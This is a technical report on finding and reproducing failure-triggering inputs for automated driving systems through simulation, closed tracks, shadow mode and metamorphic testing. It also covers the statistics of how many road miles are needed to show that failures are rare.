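# Testing Autonomous Vehicles on Failure-Triggering Inputs Without Public Roads

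## The question, the vehicles and the places where they are tested

An autonomous vehicle is a car, truck or bus that drives itself under stated conditions without human supervision. Its automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that do the driving. Robotaxis are the best-known kind of autonomous vehicle. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs them in ten major cities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026).

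Autonomous vehicles can drive for long stretches without trouble and then fail on one particular input. Waymo told the US road-safety regulator that on 20 April 2026 one of its empty cars came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road, detected the water, slowed down and kept going (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood, in San Antonio, swept the car away.

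Waymo could have tested for this fault by flooding a lane on a proving ground, simulating one, or using recordings of standing water, which a company with a large fleet probably has. It is unclear whether any of these tests would have exposed the fault, or whether anyone would have thought to try them. The same uncertainty applies to a stopped school bus with its arm out, or a car cutting in at a certain gap. Can developers find and test such inputs in simulation, on closed tracks and with recorded data, without exposing the public to the vehicle? Regulators already expect a mixture of evidence. The first global rules for ADSs, which a UN vehicle-standards forum approved in June 2026, call for simulation, track testing and real-world trials, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

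### How an ADS drives, and where a failure starts

An ADS repeats four steps many times a second. In perception, software uses the raw output of cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) to work out what is around the car, where the lane runs and how fast everything is moving. Prediction estimates where other road users will go over the next few seconds. Planning picks the car's path and speed, and control turns that plan into steering, braking and acceleration. Some newer systems merge several of these steps into a single neural network, which still does the same jobs but makes the boundaries between them harder to see.

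A flooded lane could cause any of the four to fail. Perception might mistake still water for smooth asphalt. Prediction might fail to anticipate that the van ahead is about to stall in the water. Planning might rate the water as passable at low speed, and control might brake as if the road were dry and stop too late. A bystander would see much the same result each time, a car in the water. In San Antonio the car had detected potentially untraversable water, so it did not simply miss the hazard, but it could still have misjudged the depth. Waymo gave no cause in the filing.

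In autumn 2025 some Waymo cars that had stopped for a school bus set off again while its stop arm was still out. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributed this to a software release that changed how the automated driving system (ADS) predicts what other road users intend. The ADS sometimes computed that the car was in the bus's way and ought to move. That software would probably have passed a test of bus recognition on thousands of photographs. Waymo also recalled cars that drove at speed into freeway construction zones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), it attributed this to the ADS giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the zone. Anyone who wants to reproduce a failure therefore has to know, or guess, which part of the ADS needs realistic input.

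Failures like these can happen without a broken part. The international standard for them is ISO 21448, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), and engineers usually call the subject SOTIF. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctioning electronics and software faults, while ISO 21448 covers systems that work as built but are still dangerous, either because the specification has a gap or because a component performs less well than the job requires. In the standard's public draft, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), one example of a gap is an uncommon road sign that the specification doesn't cover. Both kinds of weakness are called "functional insufficiencies", and a car can have one for years without harm until something on the road triggers it.

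### Scenarios, triggers and edge cases

Every ADS has an operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions its developer designed it for. A robotaxi's ODD might include city streets in light rain but exclude snow. The developer can change the ODD. After the flood, Waymo excluded times and places with a raised risk of flooded fast roads, as a stopgap. But the weather can change mid-trip. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that an ADS also needs an acceptably safe response when an unforeseen event suddenly takes the car outside its ODD. Tests run strictly inside the ODD don't check that response.

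A scenario is a described sequence of road events, including the other road users and conditions, used to test the ADS. "The car approaches a flooded lane at 40 mph at dusk with a van close behind" is a scenario. Engineers usually leave some of its numbers adjustable (water depth, approach speed, the gap to the van), so one description yields thousands of concrete tests.

A triggering condition, or trigger, is the feature of a scenario that sets off an unsafe response. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the example of a cruise-control system whose radar has too narrow a field of view for bends. The system works as intended without the trigger, but when there is a slower vehicle ahead in the lane on a curve, the narrow view leads to hazardous behaviour. The slower vehicle and the curve are each harmless on their own, so the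 trigger is the combination. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) treats triggers in general as combinations, so when the ADS fails to detect an object, the trigger includes both the object and whatever helped to hide it, such as bad weather or the object's odd appearance. A tester who recreates the object but not the weather may therefore see no failure. The standard's term for a condition that has not yet been shown to set off the unsafe response is a "potential" triggering condition, as *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) explains.

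An edge case is a rare or extreme scenario, and the ADS may handle it perfectly well. People often use the term interchangeably with "trigger", but a trigger makes the ADS fail and need not be rare. A fallen tree across the road in a night-time hailstorm is an edge case, and a car that simply stops has coped with it. Collecting unusual scenarios is therefore not enough to find failures. Ordinary scenes can also contribute to a failure, as when a school bus letting children off was part of a trigger.

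ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. That gives four areas (the standard's own words are "hazardous" and "not hazardous"):

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

SOTIF work aims to make area 3, the set of unknown and hazardous scenarios, as small as possible, according to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023). *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes the usual route for a single scenario. When a simulated layout makes the navigation software break a safety limit, engineers flag the scenario as belonging to area 3. Since they now know about it, they can move it to area 2. They then change the system until the scenario belongs in area 1, and they can repeat the same test using the stored layout.

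The size of an area in this picture represents the number of scenarios in it, not the risk they carry, as *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out. Moving a thousand scenarios out of area 3 may do little for safety if cars almost never meet them. The sorting also holds for only one version of the software, because an update can make a familiar scenario unsafe again without anyone noticing. Waymo's cars had long had features meant to keep them out of a bus's way, but the school-bus behaviour appeared only with the August 2025 release.

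### Where developers test

The least realistic test environment is open-loop replay on a computer, where engineers feed recorded sensor data to the ADS and compare its output with the right answer or with what the human driver did at the time. Because the recording is fixed, the ADS's actions can't change the data it receives next. If the ADS brakes for the water but the car that made the recording did not, the next frame still shows the car rolling forward. Replay can therefore show whether perception detects the water, but not whether the car would have stopped in time.

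Closed-loop simulation removes that limit, because the actions of the ADS change the scene it faces next. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (2021) describes a loop in which a test program first sets the starting conditions, such as the speed of another vehicle. At each time step, the ADS receives simulated sensor information and returns control commands, while the test program may also adjust the other vehicles, for instance by making one accelerate. The simulator uses the commands and any adjustments to compute the next state of the world, and the cycle repeats. Over repeated cycles, a small error can grow into a crash or the ADS can recover from it.

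How realistic the simulation has to be depends on the fault. Some simulators skip perception and give the ADS a ready-made list of objects. This may be enough if the fault lies in planning, because the planner can work from a list entry for deep water 60 metres ahead. If the fault lies in perception, the virtual water has to reflect light and laser pulses much as real water does, which is far harder to achieve. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how an ADS behaves in a simulator and how it behaves in the physical world. Because of this gap, simulated tests produce some crashes that a real car would not have and miss some that it would.

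The next step up keeps the virtual world but runs the driving software on the car's real computer. Engineers call this hardware-in-the-loop testing, whereas software-in-the-loop testing runs the software on an ordinary machine. Using the real computer especially helps expose timing faults, because a planner that finishes on time on a server may finish late on the car's processor. Such rigs can also be used outside a laboratory. Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, applied their analysis of triggers to a collision-avoidance function on a mobile platform they had built.

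On a closed track, the car, the tyres and the water are real, but the other road users are soft dummies, robots or professional drivers, and the public is kept out. Testers can also try manoeuvres that nobody would permit in traffic. The research car in *EDGAR* (2023) has one mode for public roads, with limits on speed, acceleration and steering rate and a safety driver who can override the software. Another mode, used only in test areas, removes the software's acceleration limits and allows speeds up to 130 km/h. However, every track run takes staff, time and equipment, and the car meets only situations that someone has arranged.

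Testing on public roads with a safety driver exposes the vehicle to situations nobody arranged. The safety driver sits in the test vehicle and must take over when the ADS errs. Taking over gives other people some protection, but it also cuts the experiment short. Once the driver has braked, engineers can only estimate, usually with a simulation, whether the car would have stopped by itself. Driverless service is the most realistic setting, but it has no safety driver, so a failure can directly endanger the public.

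This order of realism is only approximate. Replay uses sensor data recorded on a real street, but nothing in it reacts to the vehicle being tested. A closed-loop simulation may include those reactions but have rather poor images.

Passive running does not fit neatly into the order. A human drives an ordinary car on ordinary roads while the driving software runs in the background. The software receives live sensor data and records what it would have done, but it is not connected to the steering or brakes. The EDGAR team calls this "ghost mode"; the more common name is "shadow mode". Tesla was the first company to propose it explicitly for mass-produced cars, as a way of selecting useful data, according to *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023). Moments when the software disagrees with the driver are worth examining, such as when the driver stops at the water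 and the software would have gone on. Passive running therefore uses public roads without exposing the public to the software's mistakes. It is still an open-loop test, because the human's driving determines what the software sees next. If the driver turns round at the first sign of flooding, the car never gets close enough to the water for the software to make its mistake.

### Reproducing, finding and measuring

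The rest of this report is about whether tests away from public roads can reproduce known triggers, find unknown ones, and measure how often the ADS would fail in real traffic.

Suppose a developer hears about the San Antonio flood and builds a flooded lane on its track. The real car drives up to the water a hundred times and fails to stop in thirty of the runs (the numbers are invented). The developer has reproduced the failure, so its engineers can look for the cause, change the software and repeat the runs. But they knew to build a flooded lane because a car had already driven into one. The runs don't help them predict the next trigger, which may have nothing to do with water and could involve school buses, for example.

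Nor do the runs give a frequency. The number of failures per mile depends on how often the car meets each scenario, which is called its exposure, as well as on how often it fails there. If e is the exposure of a scenario per mile and p is the chance of failure once the car is in it, then

failures per mile = e₁p₁ + e₂p₂ + e₃p₃ + …

with one term for every scenario the car can meet. The track has supplied a single p, about 0.3, and only for the depths and speeds that the engineers chose. If cars meet such a lane once in a million miles, flooding adds 0.3 failures per million miles. If they meet one once in a hundred million miles, it adds 0.003. The track results are identical in both cases. Scenarios in area 3 also belong in the sum, and nobody has either number for them.

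Finding inputs that trigger failures doesn't show how often a vehicle would meet them on the road. A computer search can find five hundred simulated crashes without measuring how many miles a vehicle would drive before meeting one of those scenarios. ISO 21448 accordingly has one clause for evaluating known scenarios and another for unknown ones. In *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, ASAM, an association that writes technical standards for vehicle testing, likewise separates proving that the system drives safely in known scenarios from proving that it is sufficiently unlikely to meet unknown, unsafe ones.

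Exposure is hard to estimate even for a known trigger, because triggers and scenarios tend to occur together. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* notes that ISO 21448 requires developers to account for this dependence when they use exposure to argue that a risk is low. Heavy rain, for example, floods the road, blurs the cameras and lengthens the braking distance. Multiplying the share of miles with flooding by the share of miles with poor visibility, as if the two were unrelated, would greatly underestimate how often they occur together.

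## How many miles it takes to show that failures are rare

A developer can measure a car's overall failure rate by driving it on ordinary roads, where every scenario occurs at its real frequency, and counting the failures. This doesn't require knowing the exposure or the failure chance for any single scenario. The problem is how far the car has to drive, which Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the US research organisation RAND.

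"Driving to Safety" uses human drivers as the benchmark. In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads in nearly 3 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or about one every 92 million miles.

### Driving without a failure

Suppose a car has the same small chance F of a fatal crash in every mile, whatever happened in the miles before. Its reliability R is 1 − F, the chance that it gets through one mile without a fatal crash. The chance that it gets through n miles is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. A car slightly worse than the benchmark could still get through by luck, so the tester keeps driving until that luck would be improbable. For a confidence level C, the tester stops when such a car would have had a chance of only 1 − C of getting this far:

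Rⁿ = 1 − C, so n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

At the human death rate, R is 0.9999999891 and ln(R) is about −0.0000000109. For 95% confidence, ln(0.05) is −2.996. Therefore

n = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, would need about 12.5 years. A handy shortcut at 95% confidence is to divide 3 by the failure rate.

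Here, "95% confidence" means that a car worse than the benchmark would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean run. The probability that this car is safe also depends on how likely it was to be safe before the test began, so it may not be 95%.

### Measuring the rate itself

A clean run is the best case. If deaths do occur, the tester has to estimate the rate from them, and after x deaths in n miles the estimate is x/n. A count of rare, independent events typically varies by about √x, so the 95% margin of error is 1.96√x deaths either way. As a fraction of the count, that is 1.96/√x. To bring the fraction down to 20%, the tester needs

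x = (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths

At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 96 deaths would be expected over about 8.8 billion miles, which the same fleet would need about 400 years to drive. Nobody would approve a test programme that needs 96 deaths to produce a result.

Kalra and Paddock did the same sums for injuries and crashes, which are much more common:

| What the miles have to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
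|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than this, with no failures on the way (95% confidence) | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% (95% confidence) | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than human drivers (95% confidence, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The mileage in the last row rises quickly as the car's advantage shrinks. Showing that a car's death rate is only 5% lower than that of human drivers would take 215 billion miles. A test fleet can therefore provide some evidence about crashes but much less about deaths. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015. That was enough for other researchers to suggest that the cars might have fewer crashes with only property damage than human drivers do, but not enough to compare injuries or deaths.

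The benchmark also varies. The US rate was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, well above the 2013 figure. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list thread among safety engineers, Koopman (2025) adds that human crash rates depend on many factors and that companies have an incentive to choose a flattering comparison, such as comparing their crash rate in easy driving conditions with a human average that includes hard ones.

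### Proof before release, and what simulation can't supply

In the same thread Derek Jones, a software engineer, called the 400-year figure "just silly" because it assumed only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that RAND was asking how anyone could justify allowing mass operation. A fleet of 100,000 cars is already in mass operation, so the public would be exposed to the risk before there was enough evidence to rule it out. He compares the problem with aviation, where the regulator can see in retrospect that most large airliners had few accidents, but has to decide at certification whether a new type will be one of the rare bad ones. The miles that today's driverless fleets cover in service are also evidence gathered after release.

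The RAND figures therefore count against road testing as proof of safety before release. Simulation can cover far more miles. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, reported that Waymo had driven some 20 million miles on roads and simulated more than 10 billion, which exceeds the 8.8 billion in the table. But the formulas give a failure rate only for the conditions in which the car drove the miles, so simulated miles give only the failure rate in the simulator. Kalra and Paddock wanted simulation and other methods to supplement road driving, and they warned that even then it might be impossible to establish safety before release.

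*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) divides the difference between simulated and real-world estimates of the failure rate into three parts: chance variation in the simulated sample, chance variation in the road sample, and the simulator's bias, which is the gap between its true failure rate and the real one. More simulated driving reduces only the first.

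The paper's example uses made-up data. In 500 real scenarios the car has 17 near-misses, a rate of 3.4%, and in 2,000 simulated ones it has 45, or 2.25%. The engineers want 95% confidence that the two estimates agree to within 2 percentage points. They get 83%, so they improve the simulator, and the new version just passes. They then run 50,000 simulated scenarios, which put the simulator's near-miss rate between 2.69% and 2.98%. The real-world estimate of 3.4% is outside this narrow range, and a tolerance of 2 points is more than half the rate being measured. Deaths, unlike near-misses, are too rare to show up in 500 scenarios, so a simulator that was badly wrong about deaths could pass this check simply because both samples contained none. Checking its death rate directly would take roughly as many road miles as the simulator was supposed to save.

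A single known trigger can be tested with far less driving. Suppose cars meet a flooded lane once in a million miles, and a car stops correctly in all of 300 track runs. The failure-free formula then gives 95% confidence that the car fails at less than 1% of flooded lanes, or less than once in 100 million miles. Showing this on the road would take 300 million miles. The track result still depends on realistic runs and on real-road data about how often cars meet flooded lanes. Importance sampling, covered in a later section, similarly reduces the testing needed for rare events in simulation.

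### Giving credit for earlier evidence

Kalra and Paddock's calculation considers only the car's mileage. Strigini, of City, University of London, thinks this is unrealistic, because anyone developing a vehicle would take many precautions that give some confidence in it beforehand. A Bayesian calculation starts from that confidence and updates it with each mile. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applied a cautious version of this method to autonomous vehicles, and the 2020 paper extended it.

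Ordinary Bayesian methods require a complete starting distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Hardly anyone could justify one. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial belief from the assessor, such as "I am 90% confident that the car meets its safety target". Among the starting distributions that fit this belief, the method uses the one that gives the lowest final confidence.

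In Zhao and colleagues' example, the target is a car a hundred times safer than human drivers, but the test only has to show that the car is no worse than them. If nobody dies during the test, the least favourable starting assumption is that the car either only just meets its target or is only just worse than a human driver. These two possibilities are hard to tell apart by driving. The worse car would complete a million miles without a death 98.9% of the time, and the better one 99.99%, so a million miles without a death raises the odds in favour of the better car by only about 1.1%.

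A final confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. An assessor who starts at 90% has odds of 9 to 1, which need to grow by a factor of 2.1. This takes 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's 275 million. An assessor who starts at 10% has odds of 1 to 9, which need to grow by a factor of 171. This takes 476 million miles.

Evidence from simulators and tracks can therefore reduce the road miles needed by raising the starting confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from failure-free simulated driving, the record of similar systems, and a simple safety subsystem that can stop the car. Engineers can verify that subsystem by conventional means because it contains no machine learning. But 90% confidence that a car is a hundred times safer than a human is a very strong belief to hold before road testing, and the paper leaves open how to justify a belief that strong. In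 Strigini's summary, confidence after safe operation "depends heavily" on the confidence beforehand.

He and Bev Littlewood had found the same difficulty with airliners in 1993. The limited flying done before certification added almost nothing to whatever confidence engineers already had that the probability of an accident was as low as one in a billion per hour, and other kinds of evidence couldn't plausibly support that claim either. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, was disappointed that the RAND report cited neither this work nor a similar aerospace paper by Butler and Finelli.

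The cautious method requires many more miles once there are deaths. To show a death rate 20% below that of human drivers after 43 deaths, it requires 79 billion miles, even with the 90% starting confidence, while the classical calculation requires about 5 billion.

### What a software change does to the miles

All these calculations assume that the car doesn't change during testing. But developers update their software constantly, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires the test miles behind a reliability claim to come from the same version. Koopman points out that every update could invalidate previous experience, and that updates may come every week. In a week, the 100-car RAND fleet would cover 420,000 miles, less than 0.2% of the miles it needs.

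Discarding every old mile seems too strict, since many updates barely change how the car drives. Zhao and colleagues (2020) calculated how much of the old mileage an assessor could keep. In their example, an old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor wants the same 95% confidence in its replacement. An assessor who is certain the new version is no worse needs no further miles. One who is 99% sure needs about 19 million, and one who is 80% sure needs about 170 million.

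The last figure is higher than even the 69 million miles the old version needed from scratch, because the assessor starts with different beliefs about each version. For the old version, the assessor had 90% confidence that it met a very strict target. For the new one, the assessor has only an 80% belief that it compares well with the old. Evidence that the update made nothing worse therefore matters most, and a developer can gather some of it off the road by repeating old tests. An update introduced Waymo's school-bus fault, so the miles its cars had driven before August 2025 could not have revealed it.

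A downward trend in disengagements can't replace the miles needed to show that failures are rare. A disengagement is a moment in a road test when control passes from the software to the safety driver, and the rate usually drops as the software matures. Zhao and colleagues fitted statistical trend models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagement data and found them useful for planning further tests. They argue against using the models to decide whether a car is safe, partly because cautious drivers take over unnecessarily and inattentive ones miss real danger. A new version can also depart from the trend, and the forecast won't reflect this until that version starts failing, which is too late to decide whether to release it.

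Evidence from past driving also counts for less when conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of an unchanged car that moves from winter to summer driving in one city. Adverse scenarios are less common in summer (9% against 14%), and the assessor is 90% confident that the car is no more likely to fail then. Even so, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 failure-free summer ones. Poor records can also make an assessor too optimistic. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that this can happen even to an assessor who tries to be cautious, if the logs record a safety monitor's mistakes without distinguishing false alarms from missed dangers.

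### Why fixing known surprises may not be enough

Road miles also reveal new triggers, and developers can fix each one as it appears and keep driving to find more. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, argued that this approach might never reach acceptable safety if the real world's surprises have a heavy tail. A heavy tail means that there are so many rare kinds of surprise that together they make up much of the risk.

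How much a road test can reduce risk depends on how many kinds of surprise there are. In each of two hypothetical towns, a car meets a surprise once every 10,000 miles on average, so a million-mile test turns up about 100. The first town has ten kinds of surprise, each occurring about once in 100,000 miles. The car meets every kind about ten times, and the engineers remove the risk by fixing all ten. The second town has 100,000 kinds, each occurring about once in a billion miles. The 100 surprises are nearly all different, and fixing them removes about 0.1% of the risk, so the next million miles will bring roughly 100 more.

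Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, shows how ordinary things can combine into a surprise. A person with a hand on a fixed stop sign is a pedestrian who may want to cross, but a person holding up a stop sign on a loose pole is a road worker, and the car should stay put. He also doubts that every fix works, pointing to Waymo's trouble with school buses after a school district tried to help train the cars. Very rare events become visible once a company puts many more cars on the road, a lesson that Squair (2018), in *Internal Concerns at Uber Before March Fatal Crash*, drew from Koopman's argument.

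How heavy the tail is remains an open question. Koopman wrote in 2018 that a heavy tail "could" defeat the approach, and he still treats it as an expectation rather than a measured result. Other researchers have a similar worry, which Liu and Feng call the "long-tail challenge" in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022). Ordinary software provides an older precedent. Zhao and colleagues (2025) cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

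Targeted tests can help find rare triggers. Zhao and colleagues consider a car with a single fault that affects a fraction q of the scenarios in real driving. The chance of missing the fault in t randomly chosen scenarios is (1 − q)ᵗ. If each targeted test has a chance d of exposing it, the chance of missing it is (1 − d)ᵗ, so targeting is better whenever d is greater than q. With q at 1 in 10,000 and d at 1 in 100, 300 random tests would miss the fault 97% of the time, and 300 targeted tests would miss it 5% of the time. But tests spread over the wrong kinds of scenario can do worse than random driving, and even tests that cover every category on the testers' list leave the remaining risk unknown.

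### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

The two towns produce the same number of surprises, but their logs look different. In the first, every kind turns up again and again. In the second, almost every kind turns up once. An estimate that goes back to I. J. Good and Alan Turing uses this difference. Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, defines the "missing mass" as the total probability of everything that hasn't yet appeared in a sample, and gives the estimate as

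missing mass ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (size of the sample)

Suppose a developer has this log from 1,000,000 miles, with no more than one surprise in any mile (the numbers are invented):

| How often the kind appeared | Number of kinds | Encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 40 | 40 |
| Twice | 15 | 30 |
| Three times or more | 25 | 330 |

The missing mass is 40/1,000,000, or 0.00004 per mile, so the car should meet a kind of surprise that isn't in the log about once every 25,000 miles. Exactly 40 of the million logged miles contained a kind of surprise that appears in no other mile. If any one of those 40 miles were left out of the log, its surprise would be new to the rest, so 40 in a million is a sensible guess for the chance that the next mile contains a new kind.

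Before any fixes, this car met a surprise every 2,500 miles. If the engineers fix all 80 kinds perfectly, it will still meet an unfamiliar one every 25,000 miles, a tenth as often. The remaining surprises may account for more or less than a tenth of the danger, because the estimate doesn't include injuries. If one in a thousand of them led to a death, there would be a death every 25 million miles, well over three times the human rate.

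The estimate assumes that miles are independent draws from one fixed distribution, which real miles aren't. One storm can flood roads for a whole afternoon, and a log from a dry summer is of little use for predicting winter. The estimate also assumes that a person or software notices every surprise, and it depends on how finely the engineers sort the surprises. If they put a flooded lane and a burst water main in the same category, two single sightings become one kind seen twice and the estimate falls. If they sort so finely that all 400 encounters count as different, it rises tenfold. Even with the sorting fixed, a count of 40 could easily have been 28 or 52 by chance, which would put the next unfamiliar surprise anywhere from 19,000 to 36,000 miles away.

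Biologists use related methods to estimate how many species they haven't yet found. The StreetWise project aims to collect every scenario an automated vehicle may meet in everyday traffic. In a thesis for the project, Celin applied these methods to a database of real traffic to estimate how many classes of scenario there are.

The database has to come from real traffic. If engineers ran the same count on a million simulated miles, they would learn only how many of the simulator's possible kinds of event had not yet appeared, because a kind that nobody programmed cannot appear however long the simulation runs. Tests that deliberately seek out danger change how often each kind appears, and the estimate relies on those frequencies.

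People can drive the cars for all of this while the ADS runs passively. The log will still contain floods, loose animals and odd road signs at their natural rate. It will lack the surprises that an ADS causes by its own driving, such as an impatient driver's reaction to a robotaxi that has stopped for no obvious reason.

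## Changing one input at a time to find what causes a failure

The recording of a drive on which the car failed might show a flooded lane, dusk, a van behind the car and a streetlight reflected in the water, but not which of these contributed to the failure. To find out, engineers can rebuild the scene, change only one factor and run the ADS again. If the car drives into the water at dusk but stops at noon, with the same water depth, speed and van, then the lighting made the difference in that scene.

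Engineers can also vary the software. They could have run Waymo's releases from before and after August 2025 past the same simulated school bus, and a difference in behaviour would have suggested that the update caused the failure.

This reasoning fails if something else changed too. The simulator's random numbers and the computer's timing can alter a run, so testers should repeat the unchanged scene several times to see how much the car's behaviour varies by itself. Other changes are easier to overlook. Researchers at a Fraunhofer centre in Maryland tested drone software by rotating all the objects in its simulated surroundings, which should have made no difference, but the drone had trouble landing in some orientations. The researchers had not rotated the sun, so a shadow sometimes fell on the landing pad and exposed a real weakness in how the software handled shadows.

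When a tester changes one factor in a traffic scene, some others should change with it. If the tester deletes a car that was braking, the driver behind it no longer has a reason to brake, but a simulation that keeps that driver's behaviour fixed will still show them braking. *CausalDriveBench* (2026), a test set for driving models that also process language, handles this with a graph of which road users affect which. Its software removes, moves, freezes or changes the speed of one road user, works out the consequences for those it affects, and holds the others fixed.

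### Relations instead of right answers

An engineer normally needs the right answer to score a test, but a photograph of a bend has no single correct steering angle, because many would be safe. Metamorphic testing, which software researchers proposed in 1998, instead checks a relation between two outputs. For instance, if someone adds a condition to a web search, the new results shouldn't include any page that was missing from the original results. A tester can notice a violation without knowing the complete list of correct pages.

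For a car, the relation might be that a little fog shouldn't change the steering much. If it does, at least one of the two steering angles is probably wrong. But the steering can still be wrong when the angles are similar, since an ADS that makes the same mistake with and without fog passes the test, as does a network that ignores the camera.

*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) applied this method to three neural networks that had placed second, third and sixth in a public self-driving competition. The networks computed a steering angle from camera images and did not control braking or acceleration. The tool edited the images in nine ways: changing brightness, changing contrast, blurring, shifting, scaling, shearing, rotating, and adding rain or fog with Photoshop filters.

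The strictest relation would require exactly the same angle before and after the edit. Tian and colleagues relaxed it, because a car can safely steer a little differently and the networks already made small errors on ordinary images. Their version was

(human driver's angle − network's angle for the edited image)² ≤ λ × (network's mean squared error on the original images)

where λ sets the tolerance. This does use a human answer, but only one for each original image, however many edited copies the tool makes.

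With the tolerance λ set to 5, the tool reported 6,339 errors. Fog accounted for 4,448 of them, and 4,112 of those, about two thirds of all the errors, came from a single network called Rambo. The count also depends heavily on the tolerance, as raising λ from 1 to 10 cuts rain errors from 6,133 to 63. The researchers checked the reported errors by hand and judged 130 to be false alarms, although they describe that check as subjective.

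They then retrained one of the networks on some of the edited images. Its mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 on other fog images and from 0.13 to 0.07 on rain images. So the errors were useful for training, but the test images came from the same filters as the training images. As the researchers acknowledge, real rain and fog vary with the position of the sun and the size of the drops. Performance in real weather may therefore have improved less.

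In a study published in 2019, Zhou and Sun tested a working system, the Apollo driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo first uses a map to discard lidar points outside the drivable area, such as those from buildings and trees. A neural network then detects obstacles from the remaining points. Extra points outside the drivable area should therefore never stop Apollo from detecting an obstacle on the road.

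Researchers ran the obstacle detector on 1,000 frames that Baidu's engineers had recorded, then added random points outside the drivable area and ran it again. They did this three times, adding a different number of points each time. A frame normally held more than 100,000 points before any were added.

| Random points added | Frames in which Apollo then reported fewer obstacles |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7% |
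| 100 | 12.1% |
| 1,000 | 33.5% |

Adding ten points to one frame made Apollo miss a pedestrian it had detected without them. Zhou and Sun reported the fault to Baidu in March 2018, eight days before an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Baidu's team confirmed that the fault could occur.

The percentages don't directly measure missed pedestrians. Zhou and Sun compared the number of obstacles in each pair of outputs without matching them up. This overlooks frames where a real pedestrian vanished and a false obstacle appeared, and it counts frames where only a false obstacle vanished. They also left out Apollo's tracker, which follows objects from one frame to the next. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, give the example of a camera that loses the vehicle ahead for one frame because of sudden glare. The tracker will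 very likely fill the gap, so the error won't affect braking. Even a lasting error may do no harm if there is enough space around the car.

*Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection* (2024) tested five lidar detectors, including one from Apollo, and found that removing as few as two points could noticeably worsen detection. It also examined how the changed detections degraded predictions of where other road users would go.

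### Edited scenes for current driving models

Image generators now allow much more specific edits than adding fog in Photoshop. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026), a detector lists the objects in the front camera's image, and a language model that can process images proposes at most one change. The software checks the proposal against a fixed list of allowed edits, and an image generator then makes the change. The planner runs again, still open-loop, with the new image and the same record of past motion and intended route, so any difference in its output comes from the edit.

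The relations have also become more varied. *AutoMT* (2025) uses language-model agents to derive them from traffic rules, and people check the generated pairs. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) keeps its edits within the ODD. One of its relations changes the weather to snow while keeping the lane's direction and angle, and another narrows the lane.

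Some relations require the output to change. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) includes one in which the car should slow down when day becomes night. A network that ignores its camera would fail this test. A more doubtful relation in the same paper requires a car avoiding an obstacle to keep its steering unchanged when other road users join the scene. If one of them is in the lane the car was about to swerve into, a good driver would steer differently. A violation can therefore mean that the relation is wrong, so someone has to look at the failing pair.

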